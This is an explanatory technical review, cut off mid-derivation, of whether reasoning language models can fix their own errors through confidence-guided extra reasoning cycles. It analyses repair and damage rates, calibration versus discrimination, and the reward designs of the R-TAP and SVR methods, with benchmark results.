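# Can Language Models Correct Their Own Errors by Reasoning Again When Their Confidence Is Low?

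## Think-then-answer models and how a corrected error is counted

A large language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each at random according to probabilities it calculates. Since 2024, developers have trained many of these models to write out their reasoning before they answer. These think-then-answer models do much better than earlier models at mathematics, programming and other tasks with a definite solution, but they still make mistakes. One proposed remedy is to estimate how likely an answer is to be correct and, if the estimate is low, have the model reason and answer again with its earlier attempt in view, without telling it whether that attempt was right. Experiments are needed to determine whether this procedure removes more errors than it introduces.

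### One cycle, and why there is usually only one

DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is among the best-documented models of this kind. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe a precursor, R1-Zero, which they trained to put its reasoning between one pair of markers and its final answer between another, using a template. A cycle is one pass through the reasoning and the answer. The reasoning can run to thousands of tokens and often includes revisions. Partway through training, R1-Zero began to write "wait" and rework its own steps far more often. These revisions happen within a cycle, before there is a final answer to correct. For a loop, the relevant change is in the final answer from one cycle to the next.

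The output normally ends after the answer block. Lee, Chee and Ro (2026), in *Recursive Think-Answer Process for LLMs and VLMs*, attribute this to training, which scores a single pair of reasoning and answer and so does not reward the model for continuing.

This training is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs, each output receives a score called a reward, and training makes high-scoring outputs more probable. A simple program can compute the reward for problems with checkable answers. Guo and colleagues compared final maths answers with known solutions, ran code against test cases, and rewarded correct use of the markers, but they did not grade the reasoning itself.

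*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced the method that turns these rewards into a training signal, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO. For each question the model samples a group of outputs, and each output *i* with reward $R_i$ receives an "advantage":

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

Training then raises the probability of the outputs with a positive advantage and lowers that of the others. A cap limits how much any one update can gain from changing those probabilities, and a penalty discourages drift from a reference copy of the model. The older method, PPO, needed a second model of similar size to predict the expected reward; GRPO uses the group average instead. Suppose the model samples 16 outputs, as R1-Zero did in training, and four are correct and earn a reward of 1 while the rest earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about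 0.43, so each correct output gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 outputs are right, or all 16 wrong, every advantage is zero and, as *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) points out, the question affects training only through the drift penalty.

This kind of reward depends on the answer and the format, so an output that ends in a wrong answer earns the same score whether the surrounding text expresses doubt or certainty.

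### The loops of 2023

Having a model revise its own work predates think-then-answer models. In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) used prompts alone to have one model write a draft, give feedback on it, and rewrite it using the feedback, for up to four rounds. With OpenAI's GPT-4, the score for dialogue responses rose from 25.4% to 74.6%. On grade-school maths problems it rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%, and with the weaker GPT-3.5 it did not change. The difficulty was finding the errors, as ChatGPT's feedback on the maths answers was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases. When an outside source identified the wrong answers, the gain on maths grew to more than 5 points.

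In *Reflexion* (2023), agents received a success or failure signal from their environment, turned it into a written note, and read the note before the next attempt. This improved results by 20% on a set of questions that require combining several facts. But Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, objected that gains of this sort depended on using the correct answers to decide when to stop. Those answers aren't available outside a benchmark, so a confidence estimate is supposed to take their place.

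### Confidence

Confidence here means a number, usually between 0 and 1, that estimates how likely an answer is to be correct. A loop can get this number in three ways.

A trained scoring head, which Lee and colleagues use, is a small output layer on a copy of the language model. It takes in the question and the response and returns a single number. Its developers train it on responses they have already marked right or wrong. Having the model write the number itself takes fewer resources. In *SVR*, Chen, Lin and Wang (2026) ask the model for a verdict and a confidence score after every answer. The remaining source of a confidence score is the probabilities the model gave to the tokens in its answer. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) take the geometric mean of these probabilities so that long answers don't score lower just for being long.

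Token probabilities depend heavily on what precedes the answer, although they look like the most objective of these because they are a by-product of generating the text. Kim and Kang held each answer fixed and changed only the prompt in front of it. The average score was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer, so any cut-off chosen under one prompt would be useless under the other.

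A confidence score can be good in two ways. It is calibrated if it matches the actual share of correct answers, so that 70% of answers given 0.7 are right. Expected calibration error, the usual measure, sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins. A score discriminates if it ranks right answers above wrong ones, whatever its absolute level. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures this as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Random confidence scores give an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

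Take ten answers, seven right and three wrong, and two ways of scoring them:

| | Confidence in the 7 right answers | Confidence in the 3 wrong answers | Average confidence | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score A | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.5 | 0.21 |
| Score B | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 1.0 | 0.27 |

Score A is perfectly calibrated but useless to a loop, because the loop can only send back all ten answers or none. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) use this extreme case in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* to show that calibration does not guarantee discrimination. Score B is very overconfident, yet a cut-off at 0.97 picks out exactly the three errors.

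The Brier score in the last column is the average of $(c - z)^2$, where *c* is the confidence and *z* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. Because it depends on both calibration and discrimination, it is a reasonable training objective but a poor guide to which of two confidence scores would work better in the loop. Here it is lower for A, even though the other confidence score would work better.

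Milder versions of this occur in practice. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) compared a forecasting model's written probabilities with those a simple classifier derived from the model's internal activity. The AUROCs were practically identical (0.758 and 0.756), but the written probabilities had about twice the calibration error (0.093 against 0.044).

Calibration still matters to a loop because someone has to set the confidence threshold in advance. After each cycle, the stopping rule decides whether to return the answer or run another cycle. The simplest rule returns the answer once confidence reaches the threshold. Even with a threshold of 0.9, Score B never triggers a second cycle, so the loop returns all three wrong answers as premature stops. Discrimination limits what the best threshold could achieve, and calibration makes it easier to choose a threshold without seeing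 the correct answers.

### Four transitions

From one cycle to the next, an answer can stay right, stay wrong, change from wrong to right (a repair), or change from right to wrong (damage). The repair rate *r* is the share of wrong answers that the next cycle repairs, and the damage rate *d* is the share of right answers that it damages.

In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) counted these transitions for 29 openly available models, each of which revised all of its answers once. Two of the results, from two models in Meta's Llama family, are useful to compare. They involve GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage.

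| | Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K | Llama-3.1-70B on BoolQ |
|---|---|---|
| Right, stayed right | 186 | 2,762 |
| Right, turned wrong | 44 | 159 |
| Wrong, turned right | 381 | 122 |
| Wrong, stayed wrong | 708 | 227 |
| Accuracy before revision | 17.4% | 89.3% |
| Repair rate | 35.0% | 35.0% |
| Damage rate | 19.1% | 5.4% |
| Change in accuracy (points) | +25.5 | −1.1 |

Both models had the same repair rate, and the larger one changed a much smaller share of its right answers to wrong ones. It still lost accuracy because it started with about eight right answers for every wrong one. To break even, it would have needed a repair rate of about 46%. The more accurate a model already is, the harder it is to improve its accuracy by running a second cycle on every question.

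The gain on the left is also somewhat suspect. An accuracy of 17.4% is very low for this model. Lee and colleagues list 39.7% on the same problems for the base version, before any training to follow instructions. With a better procedure, the model could probably have answered some of the 381 repaired questions correctly the first time.

### What one more cycle does to accuracy

A loop guided by confidence does not send everything back. Let *p* be the current accuracy, $g_w$ the share of wrong answers that the stopping rule sends back, and $g_r$ the share of right answers that it sends back. Wrong answers make up $1-p$ of all questions. The rule sends back $(1-p)\,g_w$ of the total, and another cycle repairs a fraction *r* of those. Right answers make up *p*, the rule sends back $p\,g_r$ of the total, and another cycle damages a fraction *d* of those. So

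$$\Delta = (1-p)\,g_w\,r \;-\; p\,g_r\,d$$

Setting both shares to 1 gives the case where every question goes back, and the formula then becomes the accounting identity that Zhang uses.

Suppose a model gets 70% of questions right, and a second cycle repairs 20% of wrong answers and damages 10% of right ones. Repeating every question adds 0.30 × 0.20 = 6 points and removes 0.70 × 0.10 = 7 points, a net loss of 1 point. Now suppose the rule sends back 80% of the wrong answers and only 20% of the right ones. At the same repair and damage rates, the model gains 0.30 × 0.80 × 0.20 = 4.8 points and loses 0.70 × 0.20 × 0.10 = 1.4 points, a net gain of 3.4 points. This also takes less compute, since only 38% of questions go through a second cycle.

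The pair of 80% and 20% is fairly generous. Each threshold gives one pair of $g_w$ and $g_r$, and plotting $g_w$ against $g_r$ across all thresholds traces a curve. The area under that curve is the AUROC. If straight lines join the pair (80%, 20%) to the curve's two endpoints, the AUROC is 0.80. Kim and Kang found an average AUROC of 0.70 for stated confidence across five open models, none of which reasoned at length first. A pair of 70% and 30% gives that AUROC by the same method, and with those shares the gain falls to 2.1 points.

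*A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) computes each round's accuracy from the previous round's, and reports that for one small Llama model the rates of keeping right answers and fixing wrong ones stayed nearly constant from round to round. With constant rates, a loop that sends back every question drifts towards an accuracy of $r/(r+d)$, whatever its starting accuracy, where $r$ is the share of wrong answers fixed in each round and $d$ is the share of right answers broken. In the worked example that is 66.7%, below the starting accuracy of 70%, so each extra cycle lowers accuracy slightly.

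### The assumption underneath

The formula is exact if *r* and *d* are the rates for the answers that the rule sends back. To make predictions with it, one usually has to assume that the rates measured over all answers also hold for those sent back.

There are good reasons to doubt that low-confidence answers have the same repair and damage rates as answers overall. Low confidence should pick out hard questions, where a second attempt may well fail too. Zhang likewise distinguishes spotting a wrong answer from predicting whether a revision will help. A right answer with low confidence may be right by luck, and another cycle could easily change it. If the overall repair and damage rates in the example stay at 20% and 10%, but the answers sent back have a repair rate of 15% and a damage rate of 30%, the gain of 3.4 points becomes a loss of 0.6.

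*Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) offers some support for this. It grouped 1,319 GSM8K problems by number of sentences. On the shortest problems, an extra step repaired an estimated 14% of wrong answers and damaged under 1% of right ones. On the longest, where the model had made more errors, it repaired 4% and damaged 7.5%. This evidence is suggestive at most, because the extra step was a second model choosing between two candidate answers, and Reitich picked sentence count after trying six features of the problems. Still, the extra step repaired the smallest share of errors where errors were most common, and that pattern would hurt a confidence-guided loop most.

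### What a fair test has to measure

Training a model to loop may raise its final score just by improving its first attempt, so a higher final score alone does not show that the loop corrects errors. A test also has to report the trained model's first-cycle accuracy, measured with a procedure that tests the first attempt fairly.

An evaluation of revision also needs the transition counts, which are the number of wrong answers that became right and the number of right answers that became wrong. Zhang checked two models whose accuracy on GSM8K hardly changed after revision. OLMo-3-7B had 533 right answers before and after, because its checking step kept every answer. Phi-4-reasoning-plus went from 1,220 right answers to 1,216, correcting 27 wrong answers and changing 31 right ones to wrong. Only Phi-4-reasoning-plus was revising its answers, so it was the only one of the two that a better stopping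 rule could have helped.

The number of cycles used shows whether the stopping rule has any effect, since a loop that always runs to its limit makes no use of confidence. But it is a crude measure of compute, because a later cycle reads the earlier attempt as well as writing a new one. Chen and colleagues therefore count prompt and output tokens across all cycles.

That total makes the last measurement possible, a comparison between methods that use the same number of tokens, which Huang and colleagues asked for in 2023. The natural baseline is majority voting, also called self-consistency, which samples several independent answers and returns the most frequent one. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, R1-Zero averaged 77.9% with single answers and reached 86.7% with voting, even though no attempt used the results of another. A correction loop that uses as many tokens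 as the vote therefore has to beat 86.7%.

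## The case for rewarding confidence during training

A think-then-answer model can write "Oops!" or "Let me try again" in its reasoning and still end on a wrong answer, because its output stops after the first answer block. Lee and colleagues designed the Recursive Think-Answer Process (R-TAP), published in March 2026, to change this through training. They argue that training should reward a model for gaining confidence from one think-answer cycle to the next and for ending on a confident answer. A model trained this way should keep reasoning until it is confident in its answer.

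Developers had already rewarded longer reasoning within a single cycle. Microsoft did this with Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a 14-billion-parameter model that is also R-TAP's main test case for text. *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (Abdin, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward that penalizes wrong answers less after longer reasoning, from close to −1 for a very short output to −0.5 once the output passes 3,702 tokens. During training, wrong outputs grew longer faster than right ones. But the model still gave one answer per question, and the reward did not depend on the model's confidence in that answer.

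R-TAP lets the model go on after an answer. If $\pi_\theta$ is the model and $q$ the question, each new cycle comes from

$$o^{(t+1)} \sim \pi_\theta\big(o \mid q,\; o^{(1)},\dots,o^{(t)}\big)$$

where $o^{(t)}$ is the reasoning and answer of cycle $t$. Every cycle therefore has all the earlier ones in view. A whole series of cycles on one question is a trajectory.

### The Confidence Generator

A second model, the Confidence Generator, produces the confidence scores. It is a copy of the language model in which Lee and colleagues replaced the layer that assigns probabilities to tokens with a trained scoring head. A sigmoid function keeps the score between 0 and 1. The generator takes the question and a single cycle as input, without the earlier cycles, and returns that cycle's confidence, $\text{Conf}^{(t)}$.

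To train it, they have the language model answer each question 128 times, one cycle each time, and compare every answer with the reference answer. If $K$ of the $N$ responses are right, the generator $C_\phi$ learns by maximising

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log C_\phi\big(q,o_i^{\text{right}}\big)\;+\;\frac{1}{N-K}\sum_{i=1}^{N-K}\log\Big(1-C_\phi\big(q,o_i^{\text{wrong}}\big)\Big)$$

The first term grows as right responses get higher scores, and the second grows as wrong responses get lower ones. Right and wrong responses carry equal weight, and the training set also contains roughly equal numbers of each. Without this balance, a generator that is right 80% of the time could give every response a score of 0.8, which would fit the labels fairly well without distinguishing right responses from wrong ones.

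The balance also changes what a score means. Even if the generator fits its objective perfectly, a score of 0.5 means only that the response is as typical of the model's right responses to that question as of its wrong ones. The chance that the answer is right also depends on how often the model gets the question right. On a question it solves 80% of the time, a score of 0.55 corresponds to an 83% chance of being right, and on one it solves 20% of the time, to a 23% chance. So the generator isn't calibrated for the answers the model normally produces, although it could still rank the responses to any one question well. R-TAP compares the scores of two cycles on the same question, which requires only a good ranking. But it also applies a fixed threshold to every question, which sets a different standard on easy questions than on hard ones.

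### Sampling, and the cut at the first correct answer

Reinforcement learning of the language model begins after the generator's initial training. For each question, the model samples 12 trajectories of up to four cycles each. Fixing the number of cycles in advance lets the hardware process many trajectories at once, but Lee and colleagues acknowledge that it wastes computation, since the model generates the later cycles even when it reaches a confident answer early.

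A program then compares each trajectory's answers with the reference answer and cuts the trajectory after the first correct one, so anything later has no effect on the rewards. The number of cycles that remain is the effective depth, $M$. For example, if a trajectory's answers are wrong, wrong, right and right, then $M=3$.

During training, the length of a trajectory depends on correctness, not on low confidence. The program checks answers against the reference answer and cuts the trajectory when one is correct. This is legitimate in training, where labels are available by design. Huang and colleagues objected to the use of correct answers at test time in the loops of 2023. But because of the cut, a trajectory that goes from right to wrong gets the same rewards as one that was right and stopped, so training never penalises the model for replacing a correct answer with a wrong one.

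GRPO then compares the 12 trajectories for the question, treating each as one output with one total reward. The model goes through 12 rounds of updates on each batch. The generator also keeps training on the same objective, because its scores would otherwise become outdated as the language model's responses changed. Continued training makes the generator harder to exploit than a fixed scorer, because if a style of response scores highly but is wrong, it soon appears among the generator's examples of wrong responses.

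### The two confidence rewards

The confidence-increase reward is the share of steps between cycles at which confidence rose:

$$R_{\text{Increase}} = \frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{t=1}^{M-1}\mathbb{1}\big[\text{Conf}^{(t+1)} > \text{Conf}^{(t)}\big]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. When $M=1$ there are no steps to count, and Lee and colleagues set the reward to 1.

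The final-confidence reward asks whether the last remaining cycle reaches a threshold $\tau$:

$$R_{\text{Final}} = \mathbb{1}\big[\text{Conf}^{(M)} \ge \tau\big]$$

They chose $\tau = 0.55$ after searching between 0 and 1 in steps of 0.05. The total adds these two rewards to three conventional ones, for correctness, format and length:

$$R = R_{\text{Answer}} + R_{\text{Format}} + R_{\text{Length}} + R_{\text{Increase}} + R_{\text{Final}}$$

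Here is how the two confidence rewards treat four trajectories, all of which end in a correct answer:

| Trajectory | Confidence by cycle | Correct answer in | Increase | Final | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30, 0.45, 0.70 | cycle 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 0.30, 0.25, 0.70 | cycle 3 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| C | 0.70 | cycle 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| D | 0.50 | cycle 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

B loses half a point because its confidence fell before it rose. The size of a change doesn't matter, so a rise from 0.30 to 0.31 earns as much as one from 0.30 to 0.70.

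The table also helps explain why one might use confidence rewards. If correctness and format were the only rewards, all four trajectories would score the same and have an advantage of zero. With the confidence rewards added and the other terms equal, the advantages become +0.90 for A, −0.30 for B, +0.90 for C and −1.51 for D. Training on a question that the model already solves every time can therefore still change how it reaches the answer.

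Whether the reward improves the model depends on the generator. Training pushes D down hardest, even though D is right on the first attempt, because the generator assigned D's answer too little confidence. A receives the same reward as C, even though A gave two wrong answers first. Of the five terms, only the length penalty favors a right first answer over a right third one.

### What remains after training

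Lee and colleagues remove the Confidence Generator before they evaluate or use the model, so no program scores answers, applies the 0.55 threshold, or sends weak answers back. After each answer, the language model's own token probabilities determine whether it ends its output or begins another block of reasoning. If R-TAP works as intended, the language model has learned during training when to stop. Removing the Confidence Generator avoids running a second model, but it leaves the user with no confidence score to inspect and no threshold to adjust.

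A visual puzzle, printed in full, gives an example of the resulting text. It asks which of five pictured flowers, labelled A to E, has five petals and three leaves on its stem. In the first cycle, the model writes that B has five petals and apparently three leaves, and notes only two leaves on D, but answers D "for now". In the second, it rejects D because of its two leaves and answers E, saying it has three. In the third, it begins with "Oops", counts only four fully visible petals on E, and answers B, which is correct.

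The model corrected its error without an outside hint, but its first cycle had already described the right flower and then chose one that contradicted the description. The wording also suggests that the early answers are drafts, since the first is worded provisionally and the second cycle describes its choice as "my second guess". Training gives a model little reason to treat its first answer as final if it rewards a correct third answer just as much.

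The other printed example comes from HMMT, a mathematics tournament for secondary-school students. A circle holds 2,025 random numbers. Every second, each number changes to the largest of itself and its two neighbours. The task is to find the expected number of distinct values after 100 seconds. The model makes off-by-one errors before reaching 2025/101 in the third cycle.

That matches the official answer in HMMT's *Combinatorics Round* (2025), where the derivation is short. After $k$ seconds each position holds the largest of $2k+1$ starting numbers. Two adjacent positions together draw on $2k+2$ starting numbers, and they hold different values only if the largest of these sits at one of the two ends. This has probability $2/(2k+2)$, or $1/(k+1)$. Summing over 2,025 adjacent pairs gives $2025/(k+1)$. The model's final answer is right, but it presents the formula as a well-known result instead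 of showing why it holds. The correctness reward and the labels used to train the generator depend only on the final answer, so neither would be affected by this omission.

### Gaps in the description

The biggest gap is that Lee and colleagues do not define $M$ for trajectories that never become correct, which have no first correct answer to cut at. If all four cycles count, a series of wrong answers with confidences of 0.30, 0.40, 0.50 and 0.60 earns the full 2 points for confidence. Trajectory D in the table earns 1 point for confidence and, if correctness is worth 1 point, 2 in total. GRPO would then treat four increasingly confident mistakes and one correct answer with too little confidence as equally good. Dropping the trajectories that never become correct would avoid this problem, but the model would lose whatever it might have learned from them. Anyone reproducing R-TAP would have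 to choose between these options, and the choice could matter a good deal on hard questions.

It is also unclear how the model learns to stop. In training, a program cuts the trajectory, so the model's own decision to stop does not affect $M$. For the model to learn that decision, the shortened trajectory would have to include an end-of-output token right after the correct answer. Training would then make stopping more likely after similar answers. Without that token, the rewards do not directly affect the choice between stopping and continuing, which R-TAP is supposed to improve. The published algorithm replaces the original responses with those up to the first correct one, but does not specify whether the token is included.

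Lee and colleagues also leave out smaller details about the conventional rewards, which they took from Open-R1, a public reproduction of DeepSeek-R1 by the company Hugging Face. The *TRL documentation*, for Hugging Face's reinforcement learning library, describes a typical format reward, which is 1 if the reasoning sits between its two markers and 0 otherwise. For a trajectory with four pairs of markers, this check could cover the whole text or each cycle separately, and Lee and colleagues don't say which. They also don't say at what length the length penalty begins, although that setting determines how much reward a model loses by taking three cycles over a question it could have answered in one.

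Finally, Lee and colleagues call a threshold of 0.55 optimal but don't name the data they used to compare candidate values. If they used the same benchmarks that they report, the results would be slightly inflated, as with any setting chosen on its test data.

### The scores

Phi-4-reasoning-plus improved on all five benchmarks that Lee and colleagues used. AIME and HMMT are mathematics competitions, OmniMath has more than 4,000 olympiad-level problems, GPQA has graduate-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench tests programming. The last column shows the standard deviation between runs that Abdin and colleagues measured for the baseline model.

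| Benchmark | Before R-TAP (%) | After R-TAP (%) | Gain (points) | Spread between baseline runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 78.0 | 83.7 | +5.7 | 4.6 |
| HMMT February 2025 | 53.6 | 60.3 | +6.7 | 6.3 |
| OmniMath | 81.9 | 86.2 | +4.3 | 0.1 |
| GPQA | 69.3 | 76.7 | +7.4 | 2.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 65.9 | 72.1 | +6.2 | not given |
| Average | 69.7 | 75.8 | +6.1 | |

The smallest gain in the table, 4.3 points on OmniMath, is the most statistically secure. The baseline's score on OmniMath hardly varies from run to run, so the gain is far too large to be explained by chance variation in sampling. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, and Abdin and colleagues warn that two averages of five runs each can differ by 5 to 10 points on it. R-TAP's 83.7% must be an average, because it does not correspond to a whole number of problems out of 30, but the number of runs is not given.

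One of the five baseline figures looks wrong. The other four match Microsoft's own results exactly, but the LiveCodeBench figure is 65.9%, while Microsoft reports 53.1% for Phi-4-reasoning-plus. The same Microsoft table lists 65.9% for DeepSeek-R1. A copying error seems the most likely explanation, though a different version of the benchmark could also account for the difference. Without LiveCodeBench, the average still rises by 6.0 points, from 70.7% to 76.7%, compared with 6.1 points when it is included.

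The cause of the gain is less clear. Microsoft had already trained this model with GRPO, using about 6,000 mathematics problems and no programming exercises. It stopped after 90 steps because further steps brought no improvement on AIME, although its cap on output length may have contributed to the plateau. A further 6 points from more reinforcement learning is therefore impressive. But Microsoft had not released its training data, so Lee and colleagues used three public collections with a total of about 800,000 examples, covering both mathematics and code. A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of the confidence rewards from that of the new data. But they also trained versions with one of the two rewards removed, and those scored lower than the full method.

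Very different models improved by similar amounts. Skywork-R1V2-38B, which takes images as well as text, went from 62.2% to 69.2% averaged over five benchmarks. Its largest improvement was on MathVista, a test of mathematical reasoning about images, where it rose from 74.0% to 82.3%. Qwen3-235B, a much larger text model from Alibaba, rose from 81.5% to 88.7% on AIME 2025. A half-billion-parameter Qwen model that had already been through reinforcement learning rose from 49.5% to 54.3% on GSM8K.

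Not all of these comparisons are like for like. In the column for single attempts, a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model appears to improve from 20.0% to 28.1% on AIME 2024. The first figure, which Lee and colleagues took from the paper that introduced the baseline's training method, equals 6 problems out of 30. The second does not correspond to a whole number of problems, so the two were apparently measured differently. The neighbouring column is the better guide because it averages 32 runs for both versions of the model. It shows a smaller but still substantial rise, from 15.6% to 22.3%.

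The most informative comparison uses Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a smaller model for images and text, because it includes ordinary reinforcement learning as a control. The original model averages 53.3% across five benchmarks. Plain GRPO raises the average to 57.9%, and NoisyRollout, which adds distorted images during training, raises it to 59.5%. R-TAP starts from the NoisyRollout version, reuses its training questions, and reaches 66.2%. New questions therefore cannot explain the last 6.7 points, although the R-TAP version did receive more training than the NoisyRollout version.

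## The case for using confidence to decide when to stop

R-TAP uses a confidence score in training and then discards the scorer. Self-Verifying Refinement (SVR), published by Chen and colleagues in July 2026, uses confidence while the model is answering questions. They argue that the balance between correcting wrong answers and spoiling right ones varies by question, so any fixed number of cycles will be too few for some questions and too many for others. The loop therefore needs a way to check each answer and stop at a good one.

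### What a good stopping rule is worth

Programming offers a fairly clean test of this argument, because running a program helps to show whether it works. *Feedback Over Form* (2026) studied small language models, of one to three billion parameters, that wrote code and then revised it for up to three rounds. Four set-ups made every program go through all three rounds. Eleven of those twelve rounds broke more programs than they fixed, and the other fixed as many as it broke. One set-up lost a net 6 problems in the first round, 7 in the second and 22 in the third. With early stopping, which left working programs alone, the number of solved problems rose over the rounds.

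Early stopping helped because it never sent working programs back for revision. If no working programs are broken, even a few repairs raise accuracy. But running code gives much better evidence than a model's assessment of its own work, so a confidence score will probably do less well.

Even a low damage rate can reduce accuracy when most answers start out right, as it did for one of the models Zhang tested. Damage can also get worse as revisions continue. In *RefineBench* (2025), a benchmark that grades answers against checklists, DeepSeek-R1 revised its own answers without outside guidance. The first revision turned 2.6% of all answers from right to wrong and 1.4% from wrong to right. The second turned 19.1% from right to wrong. Among answers that were right before each revision, the share that became wrong rose from about 6% to 43%. Part of the increase may come from shorter reasoning,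 since the model wrote 69.7% fewer reasoning tokens after its first answer. Still, stopping after one revision would have avoided most of the loss.

### One SVR cycle

Chen and colleagues built SVR on Qwen3.5-2B, a model with two billion parameters. In each cycle the model writes its reasoning, an answer and a short self-check. The self-check contains a verdict (Correct, Incorrect or Unsure) and a confidence between 0 and 1 that the answer is right. A simple program reads the self-check and returns the answer if

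$$v_t = \text{Correct} \quad\text{and}\quad c_t \ge 0.85$$

where $v_t$ is the verdict and $c_t$ the confidence in cycle $t$. Otherwise it starts another cycle, up to a limit of ten. An output that runs into its length limit cannot stop the loop, whatever its self-check contains.

An incomplete self-check adds computation but cannot make the program stop too early. The program treats a missing verdict as Unsure. If a Correct verdict has no number, the program assigns it a confidence of 0.8, which is just too low to stop. If no cycle passes the test, the loop returns the tenth answer, even if an earlier one had a higher confidence.

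Each new cycle begins with a blank conversation. The prompt contains the original problem, the beginning of the previous output, and the previous verdict and confidence. It ends with an instruction that depends on what happened:

- If the previous output ran out of space, the model should discard it and write a complete, more concise solution.
- If the verdict was Correct, the model should work through the most error-prone step again and repeat the same answer if that step holds.
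- If the verdict was Incorrect or Unsure, the model should find the specific error and write a corrected solution.

The prompt never includes a reference answer or outside score, in training or in use. It includes only the latest attempt, so it stays short however long the loop runs, whereas R-TAP keeps every earlier cycle in context.

However, SVR keeps only the first 512 characters of the previous attempt on arithmetic puzzles, 640 on grade-school problems and 900 on harder mathematics. Those 900 characters are only about 300 tokens, while an average cycle on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, used about 2,070 tokens including the prompt. The answer comes after the reasoning, so the cut will often remove it, and the model then has to check or repeat an answer it cannot see. A later SVR cycle is therefore closer to a fresh attempt with a hint than to a revision, and some of the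 damage may come from the cut removing right answers.

### Why training always runs three cycles

The stopping rule is off during training. For each problem, the model produces eight trajectories of exactly three cycles, whatever verdicts it writes. Chen and colleagues chose this because the verdicts are unreliable at first. A mistaken Correct would end a trajectory before the later cycles, where the model practices recovering from such mistakes.

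Another advantage of SVR's fixed length is that the model has to continue after a right answer, unlike in R-TAP, so the reward can penalise it for changing that answer to a wrong one.

GRPO then compares the eight trajectories. The total reward covers all three cycles, but the update applies only to the tokens of the third output. If a trajectory scores well because its first answer was right, training reinforces the third output, which may only repeat that answer. Training also never directly reinforces first answers, because the third output always follows a revision prompt, so any improvement in first answers has to carry over from training on third outputs.

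In use, the loop can run seven more cycles than it ever did in training. This may matter less than it seems, because the short prompt makes the seventh cycle look much like the third.

### SVR's reward for solutions

The reward for a trajectory averages three terms over its cycles:

$$R = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{t=1}^{3}\Big(r_{\text{solve},t} + r_{\text{verify},t} + 0.4\,r_{\text{format},t}\Big)$$

The format term is the simplest. It gives up to 1 point for an answer in the required layout, plus 1 for a complete self-check, 0 for a malformed one and −1 for none at all. The solution term is

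$$r_{\text{solve},t} = y_t\left(1 - 0.5\,\frac{\min(\ell_t, L)}{L}\right) + r_{\text{change},t} - 0.5\,q_t$$

Here $y_t$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, $\ell_t$ is the length of the output in tokens, and $q_t$ is 1 if the output reached its length limit. The scale $L$ ranges from 768 to 1,536 tokens depending on the task. The first part is therefore between 0.5 and 1 for a right answer, with higher values for shorter outputs, and 0 for a wrong answer of any length.

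The change term compares each answer with the one before, so it is zero in the first cycle. After that it combines 0.3 points for improvement, or −0.3 for the reverse, with a separate bonus or penalty:

| Change from the previous cycle | Improvement | Bonus or penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, stayed right | 0 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Wrong, turned right | +0.3 | 0 | +0.3 |
| Wrong, stayed wrong | 0 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
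| Right, turned wrong | −0.3 | −0.5 | −0.8 |

If every output is half as long as $L$, a right answer is worth 0.75. A trajectory that is right in every cycle then averages 0.95 per cycle, one that starts wrong and is right from the second cycle averages 0.70, and one that is right only in the third averages 0.25. Keeping a right answer earns the same bonus as repairing a wrong one, so the model gains nothing by getting its first answer wrong and then fixing it.

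A trajectory of right, right, wrong answers averages 0.33, which is higher than the average for wrong, wrong, right, even though the first one ends in an error. This ranking is reasonable because the stopping rule will be running when the model is in use, and it could return one of the two early right answers before the model reaches the wrong one.

### SVR's reward for the self-check

The second term trains the verdict and the confidence together:

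$$\begin{aligned} r_{\text{verify},t} ={}& 0.5\big[1-(c_t-y_t)^2\big] \;-\; 0.8\,c_t\,\mathbb{1}[v_t=\text{Correct},\,y_t=0] \\ &+\; 0.2\,\mathbb{1}[v_t=\text{Incorrect},\,y_t=0] \;+\; 0.3\,c_t\,\mathbb{1}[v_t=\text{Correct},\,y_t=1] \end{aligned}$$

The first part is the Brier score turned into a reward. The second penalises a Correct verdict on a wrong answer, in proportion to the confidence. The third rewards recognising an error. The last, which Chen and colleagues call stop readiness, rewards marking a right answer Correct with high confidence. Outputs that reach the length limit get zero for the whole term.

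A right answer marked Correct at 0.95 earns 0.78 points. A wrong answer earns 0.70 if the model marks it Incorrect at 0.05, and loses 0.71 if the model marks it Correct at 0.95. Chen and colleagues make the overconfidence penalty so large because a mistaken Correct can end the loop with a wrong answer, whereas a mistaken Incorrect mainly leads to another cycle. This understates the risk of a mistaken Incorrect a little, since another cycle can also damage the answer.

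One consequence is that the reward does not favour calibrated confidence, even though it contains a calibration term. Suppose an answer has a probability $p$ of being right and the model marks it Correct. The expected reward is

$$0.5 - 0.5p + c\,(2.1p - 0.8) - 0.5c^2$$

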